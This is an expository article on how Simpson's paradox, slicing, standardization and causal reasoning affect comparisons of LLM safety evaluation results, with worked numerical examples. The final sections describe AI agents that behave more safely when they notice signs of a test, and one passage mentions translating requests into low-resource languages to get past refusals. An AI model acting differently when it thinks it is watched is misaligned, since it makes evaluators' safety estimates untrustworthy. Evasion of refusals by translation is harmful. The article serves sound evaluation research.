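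Yang and colleagues also tested whether the reversals depended on a few records. They flipped the outcomes of a random 5% of the records involved and repeated this 10,000 times. Reversals among larger groups were more likely to persist, so they are less likely to be noise, but this doesn't show that the attribute used to divide the data is the right one.

#### Fixing the slices in advance

A defender of slice-by-slice comparison can answer most of these objections. Evaluators should choose the slices before they see any answers, give reasons for the choice and apply the same labelling rules to both sets. An analyst who labels prompts without seeing the answers can't build an inverse Simpson split, and naming the slices in advance prevents them from searching through splits for the most convenient result.

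A label is worth using if it probably affects the unsafe-response rate and the proportion of prompts in each of its categories probably differs between the sets. Language is a good candidate. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) cite research suggesting that what a model learns about safety is specific to a language, and that developers need to collect data for each one. It is harder to ensure that different teams follow the same labelling rules. Beyer and colleagues report that papers often test on part of a published set and document the selection poorly or not at all. When that happens, an outsider can't relabel the prompts.

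The reply deals well with deliberate manipulation, but only partly with factors that nobody thought to include. A team that committed in advance to slicing by language would still have ranked B above A and missed the difference in harm categories. It could have found that difference by counting how many of each model's prompts in each language concerned fraud, which requires no answers from either model. If the two models' prompts have similar category shares within each language, splitting further by category can't produce a new reversal. If the shares differ, the evaluators should divide by language and category together, but this can leave very few prompts in each slice. Ten languages and twelve harm categories make 120 slices, so a set of 500 prompts has an average of about four per slice.

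### How much could be chance

Small slices give uncertain rates. If two methods answer separate prompts, the standard error of the gap between their rates *a* and *b* is

√( *a*(1 − *a*)/*n*ₐ + *b*(1 − *b*)/*n*ᵦ )

where *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ are the numbers of prompts. The table applies this to the two-language example.

| A's rate minus B's | Gap in points | Standard error in points | Gap in standard errors | With ten times the prompts |
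|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | −8.9 | 1.3 | −6.7 | −21.1 |
| Swahili | +10.0 | 4.8 | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| English | +1.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 | +3.2 |

The overall comparison is by far the most statistically certain of the three, even though it is misleading. Chance is very unlikely to explain A's overall lead, but a small standard error doesn't show that the two mixes were alike. The English comparison, on which the claim of a full reversal depends, is the least certain. If A and B were equally safe in English, a gap of at least this size in B's favour would occur about one time in six. The data support the claim that B is safer in Swahili, but not yet that it is safer in both languages.

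The stronger claim, that B is safer in every slice, is false if A is at least as safe as B in one slice, so every slice has to pass its own test. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. With the usual one-sided 5% threshold, B must lead by at least 1.64 standard errors in each language. B's lead meets that threshold in Swahili but not in English. A strong result in Swahili can't make up for a weak one in English, because it gives no information about which method is safer in English.

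Evaluators who run many tests usually need a stricter threshold for each, since one may succeed by luck, but they don't need one when every test must succeed. If B is no safer than A in English, the evaluator can falsely claim that B is safer in every slice only when the English test succeeds by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other slices there are. However, requiring every test to succeed makes true claims harder to establish. If B is safer in all ten languages tested and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, all ten will succeed only about 11% of the time. For an 80% chance of establishing the whole claim, each test would need a nearly 98% chance of success.

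Ten times as many prompts would bring the English gap to 3.2 standard errors if the rates stayed the same, enough to pass comfortably. Few safety evaluations are that large. According to Beyer and colleagues, the sets in common use contain between 100 and 500 harmful prompts, and some papers use as few as 40 or 50. They calculate that if attacks succeed on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%, and they add that papers rarely report any uncertainty. Dividing 500 prompts equally among ten languages would leave 50 in each. A gap between 20% and 30% would then be only 1.2 standard errors if each method answered its own 50 prompts.

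Developers often don't need proof that a method is safer in every category before choosing it. In the two-language example, one-sided 95% limits put B at least 2 points safer than A in Swahili and at most 0.6 points less safe in English. A developer could reasonably choose B on those figures, depending on how much harm the extra 0.6 points in English could do. The developer should set an acceptable margin before seeing the results.

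#### When slices point in opposite directions

Sometimes the evaluator wants to know whether a method that helps in some slices does harm in others. Small slices often show gaps with opposite signs by chance, so observing such gaps doesn't settle the question. In 1985 Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon, statisticians at the US National Cancer Institute, published a test for this, motivated by treatments that benefit some groups of patients and hurt others.

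To run the test, the evaluator divides each slice's gap by its standard error and squares the result. The evaluator then adds up the squares separately for the slices that favour each method, and takes the smaller sum. That sum is large only if there is good evidence that each method is better in at least one slice. For significance at the 5% level, it must exceed 2.71 with two slices, 4.23 with three and 6.50 with five. The threshold rises because chance alone produces larger sums when there are more slices.

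In the masking example, method C was two points safer than A in English and ten points less safe in Swahili. The English gap is 3.0 standard errors and the Swahili gap 1.5, so their squares are about 9.2 and 2.2. The smaller square is below 2.71, so the test doesn't establish that the methods rank differently in the two languages. With twice as many prompts and the same rates, the smaller square would be 4.4, and the test would detect the reversal. These figures treat the two methods' answers as independent, but A and C answered the same prompts, so an exact calculation would need the results for each prompt.

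A result below the threshold does not show that the slices agree. In the comparison of A with B, B does better in both languages, so one of the two sums is zero and the test detects no conflict. It would also detect none if English had only ten prompts. Claiming that B is safer everywhere requires testing every slice, while claiming that the methods have opposite strengths requires the Gail–Simon test or a similar one. Many evaluations will be too small to support either claim.

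#### What small slices can borrow

One apparent remedy for small slices is to send each prompt many times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how little this may achieve. They studied AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, but their formula applies equally to unsafe answers. For *M* prompts with *N* answers each, the variance of the average rate is

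(τ² + *v*/*N*) / *M*

where τ² is the variance of the true rates from prompt to prompt and *v* is the average variance of a single answer to a given prompt. More answers per prompt reduce only the second term.

Suppose a slice has 50 Swahili prompts whose unsafe-response rates have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With one answer to each prompt, the standard error is 5.7 points. Ten answers to each reduce it to 4.4, and no number of repetitions can bring it below 4.2. One answer to each of 500 different prompts would reduce it to 1.8. The formula assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one population, and Milletarì and Kundu warn that a set of deliberately chosen or related tasks may need a different model. This probably applies to many safety sets, since Beyer and colleagues describe widely used ones, such as AdvBench, as highly repetitive, and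 50 variations on one request contain less information than 50 separate requests.

A hierarchical model offers more help, because it uses the other slices to improve the estimate for a small one. It treats the true gaps between two methods as draws from a common distribution, with a mean and a spread that the analyst estimates from all the slices together. The estimate for each slice is then a weighted average of its own observed gap and the common mean, where

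weight on the slice's own gap = spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

Suppose B is safer than A by an average of 4 points across ten languages, and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 3 points. B leads by 12 points in one language, with a standard error of 6. That gap gets a weight of 9/(9 + 36), or 0.2, and the estimate becomes 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6 points. The new margin of error is less than half the original. A language with the same lead and a standard error of 1.5 would have a weight of 0.8 and an estimate of 10.4. The method makes large adjustments only where data are scarce, so chance results in small slices are less likely to mislead.

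The gain depends on the assumption that the languages resemble one another. Suppose that B is 6 points less safe than A in a language that its training data left out, and that the test shows this gap, again with a standard error of 6. The hierarchical estimate is 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 4, or 2 points in B's favour. The estimate favours the less safe method, and so hides the kind of problem that a slice-by-slice comparison should reveal. An analyst can reduce this risk by letting the expected gap depend on something known about each language, such as how much of it the training data contained. Two or three slices provide too little information to estimate how much the gap varies between slices, so the result will depend heavily on what the analyst assumed about that variation. Evaluators who use such a model should publish the raw counts for each slice next to its estimates, and collect more prompts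 wherever the counts and estimates favour different methods.

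## The case for scoring both methods on one declared mix

A developer usually has to release one model to everyone, but the safer method may differ from slice to slice. Method C from the masking example is safer than method A in English but less safe in Swahili, and testing more prompts would only make both findings more certain. To choose between them, the developer has to decide how much each language counts. Demographers have faced the same problem since the 1840s, and they solve it by picking one set of weights and applying it to every population they compare.

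In December 1843 the reformer Edwin Chadwick proposed comparing English districts by the average age at which their residents died. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) describes the actuary Francis Neison's reply, given to the Statistical Society of London four weeks later. A district with many children has more deaths at young ages, however healthy it is, so Neison recalculated each district's figure as if its residents had the same mix of ages as London's. In 1883 the Registrar-General's office, which published the official death statistics, began adjusting for age routinely, using the 1881 census of England and Wales as the common standard.

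### Direct standardization

Statisticians now call this method direct standardization. To apply it to a safety evaluation, the evaluator first chooses a target mix, with a share *w*ₛ for each slice. The next step is to calculate each method's slice rates from its own prompts. The evaluator then multiplies each slice rate by the target share and adds up the results:

standardized rate of A = Σₛ *w*ₛ*a*ₛ

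If English and Swahili count equally, A's standardized rate is 16.5% (0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 30%) and B's is 11% (0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20%). The table repeats the calculation for the mixes the two teams used.

| Target mix | Method A | Method B | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's mix (10% Swahili) | 5.7% | 3.8% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Equal shares | 16.5% | 11.0% | 5.5 | 2.5 |
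| B's mix (70% Swahili) | 21.9% | 14.6% | 7.3 | 3.4 |

B is safer each time, but the gap in percentage points depends on the mix. The ratio is constant, because A's unsafe rate is 1.5 times B's in both languages and therefore on any mix. Udny Yule pointed out in 1934 that weights make no difference when the ratio is the same in every slice. But a developer who wants to know how many extra unsafe answers A would give needs the gap in points. Over a million prompts, A would give 19,000 more unsafe answers than B on A's mix and 73,000 more on B's.

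A standardized comparison can also reach a conclusion with less data than testing each language separately. The gap is about two standard errors on each of the three mixes, which passes the one-sided 5% threshold of 1.64. The English gap alone is only one standard error. This supports only the weaker conclusion that B is safer on a particular mix, not in each language, but that may be enough for the decision.

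Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, calculates how much the stronger guarantee widens the interval for evaluators who check results as they arrive and stop once the answer is clear. In a simplified case with *J* equally weighted slices, keeping a valid interval for every slice and adding the intervals up gives a result at least √*J* times as wide as an interval built for the average alone. With ten languages, the interval is more than three times as wide, so evaluators would need about ten times as many prompts for the same precision.

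### When the mix decides the winner

Methods A and C tie when Swahili makes up one sixth of the target mix. C does better below that share and A does better above it, so the ranking depends on which mix is chosen. With equal shares, A scores 16.5% and C scores 20.5%, where lower is better.

Karl Pearson and J. F. Tocher ran into this problem in 1915 when they looked for a test to compare death rates in two populations. According to Keiding and Clayton, Pearson and Tocher complained that different standard populations gave different answers and that someone would usually object to any one of them. They tried to avoid the choice by using whichever weights made the difference most significant. Some of those weights could be negative, which they called irrational. In a safety evaluation, a negative weight on Swahili would improve a method's score when it gave more unsafe answers in Swahili.

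A developer who picks the weights after seeing the slice rates could make either A or C the winner, even with ordinary, positive weights. The evaluator should therefore declare the mix before testing begins.

Declaring a range of mixes may be more realistic than declaring one. The standardized gap changes in a straight line as the shares change, so checking the ends of the range is enough. If the developer expects between 5% and 15% of prompts to be in Swahili, C leads A by 1.4 points at one end and 0.2 at the other, so it leads everywhere in between. If the range runs from 5% to 30%, C leads at one end and A at the other, so the evaluation can't rank them. With more languages, the points to check are the corners of the set of plausible mixes. Hait notes that each corner needs to meet only the ordinary significance threshold because every test has to succeed, as with a slice-by-slice claim.

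### Choosing the target

If the purpose is to forecast how many unsafe answers the public will receive, the weights should match the expected traffic, which a developer can estimate from an earlier model's logs. The drawback is that languages with little traffic barely affect the score. In a language with 0.5% of the traffic, the unsafe-response rate could rise from 10% to 50% and add only 0.2 percentage points to the score.

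Equal weights prevent this, and they suit an evaluator who thinks every language community has an equal claim to a safe model, whatever its size. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, made a similar choice when they compared simulated survey answers about affordable housing with those of 843 Americans. Their main result weighted Democrats, Republicans and Independents equally, and they then recalculated it with the party shares in their sample. Yule spent twelve pages of his 1934 paper on the equivalent for mortality, a plain average of the death rates at each age. But with equal weights, the result depends on how the evaluator divides up the list. For example, Portuguese counts twice if Brazilian and European Portuguese have separate entries.

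#### Equal weights and usage weights in PowerBench

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) report results under both kinds of weighting, but they weight models rather than languages. They sent 768 requests to 24 models in each of eight languages. 576 of the requests ask for help in shifting power, such as taking over a colleague's position. The other 192 would not shift anyone's power, but they are of kinds that models tend to refuse. A judge model recorded how often each model refused, and a lower refusal rate is not necessarily better or worse.

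Martorell and colleagues first averaged the models equally, then weighted each one by its share of the requests sent over 30 days through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. The table shows odds ratios, so a value of 1.65 means the odds of refusal are 65% higher in the first condition than in the second.

| Comparison | Equal weights | Usage weights | Usage weights without gpt-5.6-luna |
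|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi against English, when the user wants someone else to lose power | 1.28 | 1.65 | 1.05 |
| Hindi against English, when the user wants to take that power | 1.19 | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| French against English, when the user wants to take that power | 1.13 | 1.29 | 1.10 |
| AI agent against human user, all power-shifting requests | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.44 |

One model, gpt-5.6-luna, has 40% of the usage weight, and most of the Hindi result disappears without it. The greater reluctance to help AI agents barely depends on the weights. Martorell and colleagues keep gpt-5.6-luna in their main results because the concentration of traffic is real, which is reasonable if the goal is to measure what users encounter. They also warn that OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, while most people use models through applications such as ChatGPT. The weights may therefore be inaccurate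 even if usage is the right basis for weighting.

The language mix would also matter when ranking individual models with these data. hy3 refused 19.8% of the power-shifting requests in English but only 5.0% in German. deepseek-v4-pro refused 11.8% in English, its lowest rate in any of the eight languages. So hy3 refuses more often than deepseek-v4-pro in English and less often in German, and a mostly English target mix would rank the two differently from a mostly German one.

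#### Severity and the worst slice

Weighting by traffic treats all unsafe answers as equally bad. An evaluator who disagrees can multiply each category's share of traffic by a severity score and rescale the products to add up to 1. Suppose 95% of harmful requests concern fraud and 5% concern weapons. The first method gives unsafe answers to 4% of the fraud prompts and 3% of the weapons prompts, and the second gives them to 5% and 1%. With traffic weights alone, the first method is safer overall, with an unsafe rate of 3.95% compared with 4.8% for the second. If an unsafe answer about weapons counts as 20 times as bad as one about fraud, the weights become about 49% for fraud and 51% for weapons, and the second method scores better, at 2.9% compared with 3.5%. The two methods tie when an unsafe answer about weapons counts as 9.5 times as bad. People will disagree about whether the right figure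 is 5 or 500, but publishing the break-even value lets each reader see which method their own figure favors.

An average may be the wrong target when an attacker can choose the category. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can translate the request into whichever language works, and Martorell and colleagues cite earlier findings that translation into a language with little training data gets past some models' refusals. A determined attacker would face worst-slice rates of 30% for A, 20% for B and 40% for C, so C comes last even if almost all ordinary traffic is in English. The worst-slice rate is not strictly a standardized rate, since the worst slice may differ between methods, but it still can't produce a full reversal. If A is worse than B in every slice, then A's rate in B's worst slice is higher than B's maximum, so A's maximum is higher too.

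However, the rate in the worst observed slice is partly due to bad luck. If a method's true rate is 20% in each of ten languages and the evaluator sends 50 prompts in each, the highest of the ten observed rates will be about 29% on average. A method tested on many small slices will therefore look worse on this measure than an equally safe one tested on a few large slices.

### Reweighting a finished test

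Evaluators often have to correct a mix after collecting the data. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. They sort the responses into groups whose shares of the population they know, then weight each group's average by that share.

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used post-stratification when testing whether writing style affects a model's accuracy. A language model rewrote questions from three benchmarks in the styles of 1,200 invented people, such as an elderly taxi driver. It refused to rewrite some texts, including 21% of those in one benchmark, and a check removed any rewritten text that no longer contained the answer. If difficult questions dropped out more often, the remaining set would be too easy.

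To correct for this, Truong and colleagues sorted the original questions into ten difficulty levels based on how well ten models had answered them on average. They calculated each model's score at each level and weighted it by that level's share of the original benchmark. The levels depend on how models behaved, but each question has the same level for every model, so the same weights apply to all ten models' scores. The correction doesn't account for differences within a level, so if the easiest rewritings at each level were the ones that survived, the scores would still be too high.

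The mix of personas is a separate choice of target. Truong and colleagues simulated its effect on the public ranking for one of the benchmarks, a set of programming tasks, and found that a model could fall 19 places or rise 14. The simulation changed only one model's score at a time, which probably exaggerates the movement, since most of the models they tested did worse on the same personas. Their own ten models, chosen to differ widely in ability, mostly moved only one or two places.

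#### The loss of precision

Reweighting makes a score less precise when the target gives a large weight to a small slice. The standard error of A's standardized rate is

√( Σₛ *w*ₛ² *a*ₛ(1 − *a*ₛ)/*n*ₛ )

where *n*ₛ is the number of A's prompts in slice *s*. On A's own mix this is about 0.7 points. On B's mix, 70% of the weight falls on A's 100 Swahili prompts, and the standard error rises to 3.2 points.

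Each of A's Swahili prompts now counts as seven prompts and each English one as a third of a prompt. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a measure of how much precision is lost to unequal weights, called the effective sample size. It is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 1,000²/5,000, or 200. A's 1,000 prompts are therefore about as informative as 200 equally weighted ones. The true figure is nearer 150, because A's answers vary more in Swahili than in English.

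An evaluator who declares the target first can avoid most of this loss. Hait restates a rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, extended to slices with different costs, for dividing a fixed budget among them:

*n*ₛ is proportional to *w*ₛσₛ/√*c*ₛ

where σₛ is the standard deviation of a single answer in the slice and *c*ₛ is the cost of one prompt. Suppose the target gives English and Swahili equal weight. A's existing set gives a standard error of 2.3 points for that target, while 500 prompts in each language would give 1.1. Neyman's rule would put about 73% of the prompts in Swahili and reduce it slightly further, to 1.0. If a Swahili prompt cost four times as much, because it needed a translator and a Swahili-speaking judge, the rule would put 57% of the prompts there. The evaluator doesn't know the standard deviations in advance but can estimate them from a small pilot test. Most of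 the improvement comes from having enough Swahili prompts at all, so rough estimates are good enough.

#### Slices with no data

Reweighting can't make up for a category with no data. Suppose the target is 70% English, 20% Swahili and 10% Hindi, but A's team sent no Hindi prompts. English and Swahili contribute 8.1 points to A's standardized rate, and Hindi could add anything from 0 to 10, so the total is between 8.1% and 18.1%. For B, English and Swahili contribute 5.4 points. If B's Hindi rate is below 27%, B's total is below 8.1%, and B wins whatever A's Hindi rate would have been. Otherwise, the result depends on an assumption about A's Hindi rate.

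Cai and colleagues had the same problem when some models gave no valid answers for certain combinations of party and housing tenure, and reported bounds for the affected comparisons. The evaluator could instead drop Hindi for both methods, but the score would describe a product without Hindi speakers. A hierarchical model could estimate the Hindi rate from the other languages, assuming Hindi resembles them.

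A slice can also contain answers too poor to use. In PowerBench, one model refused 86% of the Swahili requests and 8% of the English ones, and another refused 48% and 18%. Martorell and colleagues judged both models' Swahili output unusable and left the two models out of the main language analysis. When they repeated the analysis with those models' other seven languages included, the main conclusions held, although two results for single languages changed in statistical significance.

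### Observed and expected unsafe answers

Direct standardization requires the number of unsafe answers a method gave in each slice, and many publications report only the total. Neison's second method, indirect standardization, works without that breakdown. The evaluator takes a reference rate for each slice, perhaps from an older model, and calculates how many unsafe answers those rates would produce on the method's own prompts. Dividing the observed total by this expected number gives a ratio, and a ratio above 1 means the method did worse than the reference. In 1851 Neison used this calculation for people "of intemperate habits". There were 357 deaths among them, compared with 110 expected at the general population's rates, a ratio of about 3.25.

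The ratio is sound for comparing one method with the reference, but comparing two methods' ratios is riskier because each is calculated on a different mix. Suppose the older model had unsafe-response rates of 5% in English and 10% in Swahili.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected in English | 45 (5% of 900) | 15 (5% of 300) |
| Expected in Swahili | 10 (10% of 100) | 70 (10% of 700) |
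| Expected in total | 55 | 85 |
| Observed in total | 57 | 146 |
| Observed divided by expected | 1.04 | 1.72 |

The full reversal is back, with A looking much safer than B although it is worse in both languages. Each method's overall ratio is an average of its ratios in the two languages, weighted by its own expected numbers. A's ratios are 0.6 in English and 3 in the other language, while B's are 0.4 and 2. English has 82% of the weight for A and 18% for B, so A's average is lower.

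Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021), in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, set out five properties that a fair comparison of hospital death rates should have. One is that a hospital with lower death rates in every patient group should rank higher. Another is that the mix of patients should not affect the result. The observed-to-expected ratio has neither of these properties, and it has only two of the five when the reference rates come from outside the data and none when they come from the hospitals being compared.

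The size of the error varies. *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios*, a study of neonatal units, considers pairs of units with identical death rates at each level of risk. Even among pairs with very similar patients, five pairs had ratios that differed by more than 20%. The comparison is valid if each method's slice rates are a constant multiple of the reference rates, but an evaluator who has only the totals can't check that. Yule concluded that indirect standardization was "hardly a method of standardisation at all", as Keiding and Clayton report.

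### Differences that the labels miss

Both forms of standardization correct only for the slices that the evaluator has chosen. The Danish statistician Harald Westergaard showed this in 1882, in an example that Keiding and Clayton reproduce. In his data, 341 Danish doctors died between 1815 and 1870, compared with 301 expected at the death rates of Danish men of the same ages, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But doctors lived mostly in Copenhagen and the provincial towns. When Westergaard used separate rates for the capital, the towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392, and doctors looked healthier than other men in the same kinds of places.

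Dividing the data by harm category as well as language reversed the order of A and B in the same way. Westergaard advised dividing the data until further division no longer changed the result, but he could divide only by what the records contained.

An evaluator who reads a standardized rate as the score A would have had on B's prompts is assuming that A's Swahili prompts were as hard as B's. Two teams that wrote their own prompts have no particular reason to expect that, and no choice of weights can correct for a difference in difficulty.

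## The case for trusting the overall rate

Comparing methods within each category and reweighting the categories both assume that prompts with the same label are alike, whichever method answered them. This assumption can fail when the label depends on what the model did. The safer method may then look worse in every category, even though the overall rates rank the two methods correctly.

### One table with two readings

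The statisticians Lindley and Novick use the same numbers in two examples in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (1979), a technical report they published as a journal article in 1981. In the first example, 40 patients take a drug and 40 do not, and success means recovery. In the second, a grower has 40 plants of a white variety and 40 of a black one, and success means a high yield.

| | Drug, or white variety | No drug, or black variety |
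|---|---|---|
| Men, or tall plants | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women, or short plants | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Men and women both recover more often without the drug, so a patient should refuse it. But a grower should plant the white variety, which yields more overall, even though the black variety does better among both tall and short plants. Three quarters of the white plants grew tall, compared with a quarter of the black ones, and tall plants yield more. Growing tall is therefore part of how the white variety produces its yield. The sure-thing principle doesn't favour the black variety, because the choice of seed changes the share of tall plants.

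Pearl points out that Simpson's 1951 paper favored separate figures in one example and combined figures in another. In the medical example, Simpson took the separate figures for men and women as the sensible guide. He preferred the combined table for a pack of cards in which two unrelated features became associated only after a contrived rule split the pack.

### Exchangeability

Lindley and Novick regard inference as reasoning from the data to a new case, such as the next patient or the next seed. A set of cases is exchangeable for you if your probability for any pattern of results stays the same when you reorder the cases. If there are many old cases and the new one is exchangeable with them, your probability that it will succeed is their success rate.

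Lindley and Novick judge recovery to be exchangeable among patients of the same sex who receive the same treatment. A new patient's sex doesn't depend on the decision about the drug, so if it is unknown, the chance that the patient is a man is about one half with or without the drug.

with the drug: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

without the drug: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

The table's overall recovery rate of 50% with the drug comes from a group that was 75% men. Lindley and Novick suggest that the doctor may have distrusted the drug and avoided giving it to women, who recovered less often. There is no reason for a new patient's treatment to follow that pattern.

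The plant example requires a different judgement because height and yield both develop after planting. A new white seed is therefore exchangeable with the 40 white plants in height and yield together. Its chance of growing tall is 75%, compared with 25% for a black seed. With those weights, the expected success rates are 50% for white and 40% for black, the same as the overall figures. The drug example also uses a weighted average, but the choice of treatment doesn't change the weights there, as the choice of seed does here.

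A hidden variable can undermine the judgement. Lindley (1982), in *The Role of Randomization in Inference*, retells the medical story with death rates and a third variable that nobody noticed during the trial. If that variable influenced who received the treatment, a new patient who chooses it for other reasons is not exchangeable with the patients who received it. Lindley also accepts that two people may judge the same data differently, and that only further experiments can bring them to agree.

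### The causal diagram

Lindley and Novick considered a causal explanation of the two stories but decided against it because they knew of no adequate mathematical definition of a cause. Pearl's explanation is entirely causal, and uses diagrams with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. In the drug story, arrows run from sex to the drug and from sex to recovery. In the crop story, they run from variety to height and from height to yield.

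Two variables can be associated along any chain of arrows that connects them. Chains that follow the arrows from the treatment to the outcome carry the treatment's effect. A chain that starts with an arrow into the treatment, called a back-door path, can create an association that the treatment did not cause. Under Pearl's back-door criterion, an analyst can split by a variable if the treatment does not influence it and splitting by it blocks every back-door path. Sex meets both conditions, but height fails the first because variety influences it. The crop diagram also has no back-door path to block.

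The two accounts agree about the drug and the crop, but they require different things of an analyst and give different answers in some harder cases. Exchangeability is a judgement about which cases resemble each other, and Lindley wrote that causation is "a personal matter, not an objective fact". A causal diagram represents claims about the world that a randomized experiment could test. Pearl argues that causal knowledge guided Lindley and Novick's judgements all along, and reports that Lindley later regretted avoiding causal language.

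Lindley and Novick also offer the practical rule of considering factors that existed before anyone assigned the treatments and leaving out those that the assignment influenced. Pearl shows that the timing of a variable is not enough to decide. Suppose two teams each write 1,000 prompts, half hard and half easy, and each tests a different method on its own prompts. Both methods give unsafe answers to 20% of hard prompts and 2% of easy ones, so both have an overall rate of 11%. Because the first team is new, a reviewer audits all of its prompts before the tests, but only the hard ones from the second team. Among audited prompts, the first method's rate is 11% and the second's is 20%. The audit label existed before any model saw a prompt, but splitting by it makes two equally safe methods look different.

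In the diagram, arrows from the team and from the difficulty both point to the audit label. Pearl calls such a variable a collider and explains it with two independent coin flips. If we know that at least one coin landed tails and that the first landed heads, then the second must be tails. Knowing that at least one landed tails therefore makes the two flips dependent. Similarly, an audited prompt from the second team must be hard. Splitting the prompts by audit label opens a path between team and difficulty that the collider otherwise blocks.

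A variable recorded after the tests can also be a good one to split by. If annotators grade each prompt's difficulty without seeing any answers, the methods can't have influenced the grades. A slice is therefore "fixed in advance" if the method had no influence on it, regardless of when someone recorded the label.

Data alone can't determine the arrows in a causal diagram. In *Comment*, a response to another article on the paradox, Christensen (2014) observes that a standard statistical model fits the table equally well whether treatment causes recovery or recovery causes treatment. He would infer causes only from a randomized experiment. Fenton and colleagues dispute Pearl's claim to have resolved the paradox, because a variable missing from the diagram could reverse every result. Pearl's criterion is valid for a correct diagram, so their objection is about how anyone could know that a diagram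 is complete. This objection is weaker against the overall rate when both methods have done identical tasks, because then nothing can have influenced which method received which task.

### Identical tasks, split by what the model said

Suppose evaluators give the same 1,000 tasks to two AI agents, one trained with method X and the other with method Y. They then divide the runs by whether the agent said it was probably being tested. All the figures are invented.

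| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model said it was being tested | 32 unsafe of 800 (4%) | 4 unsafe of 200 (2%) |
| Model did not say so | 60 unsafe of 200 (30%) | 160 unsafe of 800 (20%) |
| All runs | 92 unsafe of 1,000 (9.2%) | 164 unsafe of 1,000 (16.4%) |

X is worse in both slices but better overall, so this is a full reversal. Using identical tasks guarantees equal weights only if the slices are fixed in advance. Here the slices depend on the model's own remarks, so the weights differ even though the tasks are the same.

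X did less harm on these tasks, producing 72 fewer unsafe runs than Y, and that count stays the same however the tasks are categorized. Small samples don't explain why the slices favour Y when the overall rate favours X. The gaps in the two slices are 1.7 and 2.8 standard errors, so Y would narrowly pass the test for being safer in every slice. The choice of target mix doesn't explain the disagreement either, because standardizing would favour Y on any mix.

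Each row compares the methods on different tasks, because X and Y don't make the remark on the same ones. X makes it on most tasks, so the 200 without it are probably the most realistic. Y's 800 runs without the remark probably include many tasks that look artificial. The table shows one breakdown that would produce the same totals.

| Kind of task | Tasks | X, unsafe runs | Y, unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
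| Plainly artificial, so both models remark on it | 200 | 4 (2%) | 4 (2%) |
| Slightly artificial, so only X remarks on it | 600 | 28 (4.7%) | 100 (16.7%) |
| Realistic, so neither remarks on it | 200 | 60 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| All tasks | 1,000 | 92 (9.2%) | 164 (16.4%) |

In this breakdown, X is at least as safe as Y on every kind of task. X looks worse on tasks where the model made the remark because its group includes the 600 slightly artificial tasks, which are harder than the 200 that Y remarked on. X also looks worse on tasks without the remark because Y's group includes those 600 tasks, which are easier than the realistic ones and lower its average.

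The original table also fits other breakdowns. If only 20 of Y's unsafe runs were on realistic tasks and 140 on slightly artificial ones, Y would be much safer than X on realistic tasks (10% against 30%). Evaluators who recorded the task for each run can look up Y's results on the 200 tasks where X made no remark. A better approach is to have people grade the realism of every task without seeing the runs, and use the same grades for both methods. Truong and colleagues likewise used the same difficulty levels for all models.

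Christensen's advice about prediction leads to the same conclusion. He says a choice can depend only on variables known when someone makes it. A developer has to choose X or Y before the agent starts a task, when nobody knows whether the model will say it is being tested.

#### The low birth-weight paradox

Epidemiologists know this problem from research on smoking during pregnancy. Babies of mothers who smoke are more likely than other babies to have a low birth weight and to die in infancy. But among babies with a low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke are less likely to die. At first this suggested that smoking might protect small babies.

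Birth weight depends partly on smoking, so the low-weight babies of smokers and non-smokers are often small for different reasons. Some smokers' babies are small only because their mothers smoked. A non-smoker's baby must be small for another reason, and many of those reasons are more dangerous.

Invented figures show how the comparison reverses. Smokers and nonsmokers each have 10,000 births. In both groups, 400 babies are small because of a serious illness, and 10% of them die. In the smokers' group, smoking makes another 600 babies small and raises their death rate from 0.5% to 2%. All other babies in both groups have a death rate of 0.5%.

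| | Mothers who smoke | Mothers who do not smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Low birth weight | 52 deaths of 1,000 (5.2%) | 40 deaths of 400 (10%) |
| Other births | 45 deaths of 9,000 (0.5%) | 48 deaths of 9,600 (0.5%) |
| All births | 97 deaths of 10,000 (0.97%) | 88 deaths of 10,000 (0.88%) |

Smoking kills nine babies in this example and saves none, but the death rate among small babies is almost twice as high for non-smokers. The 600 babies who are small because of smoking lower the death rate among smokers' small babies, much as the slightly artificial tasks lower Y's unsafe rate in the runs without the remark. The example isn't a full reversal, because the rates for other births are equal, but a researcher who looked only at small babies would wrongly conclude that smoking protects them.

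### What a test-wise model does after release

A defender of slices can correctly reply that real users don't leave signs of a test. If X behaves well because it notices those signs, its 9.2% is a poor forecast for deployment. The overall rate is still the right figure for measuring harm on these tasks, but to estimate harm after release, evaluators need to know what X would do without the signs.

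The runs without the remark don't provide this. Lindley and Novick, citing the psychologist Frederic Lord, note that the crop trial contains no information about the yield of white plants that someone *made* grow tall. Similarly, X's 30% comes from runs in which it happened not to make the remark. X may also have noticed the test in some of those runs without mentioning it.

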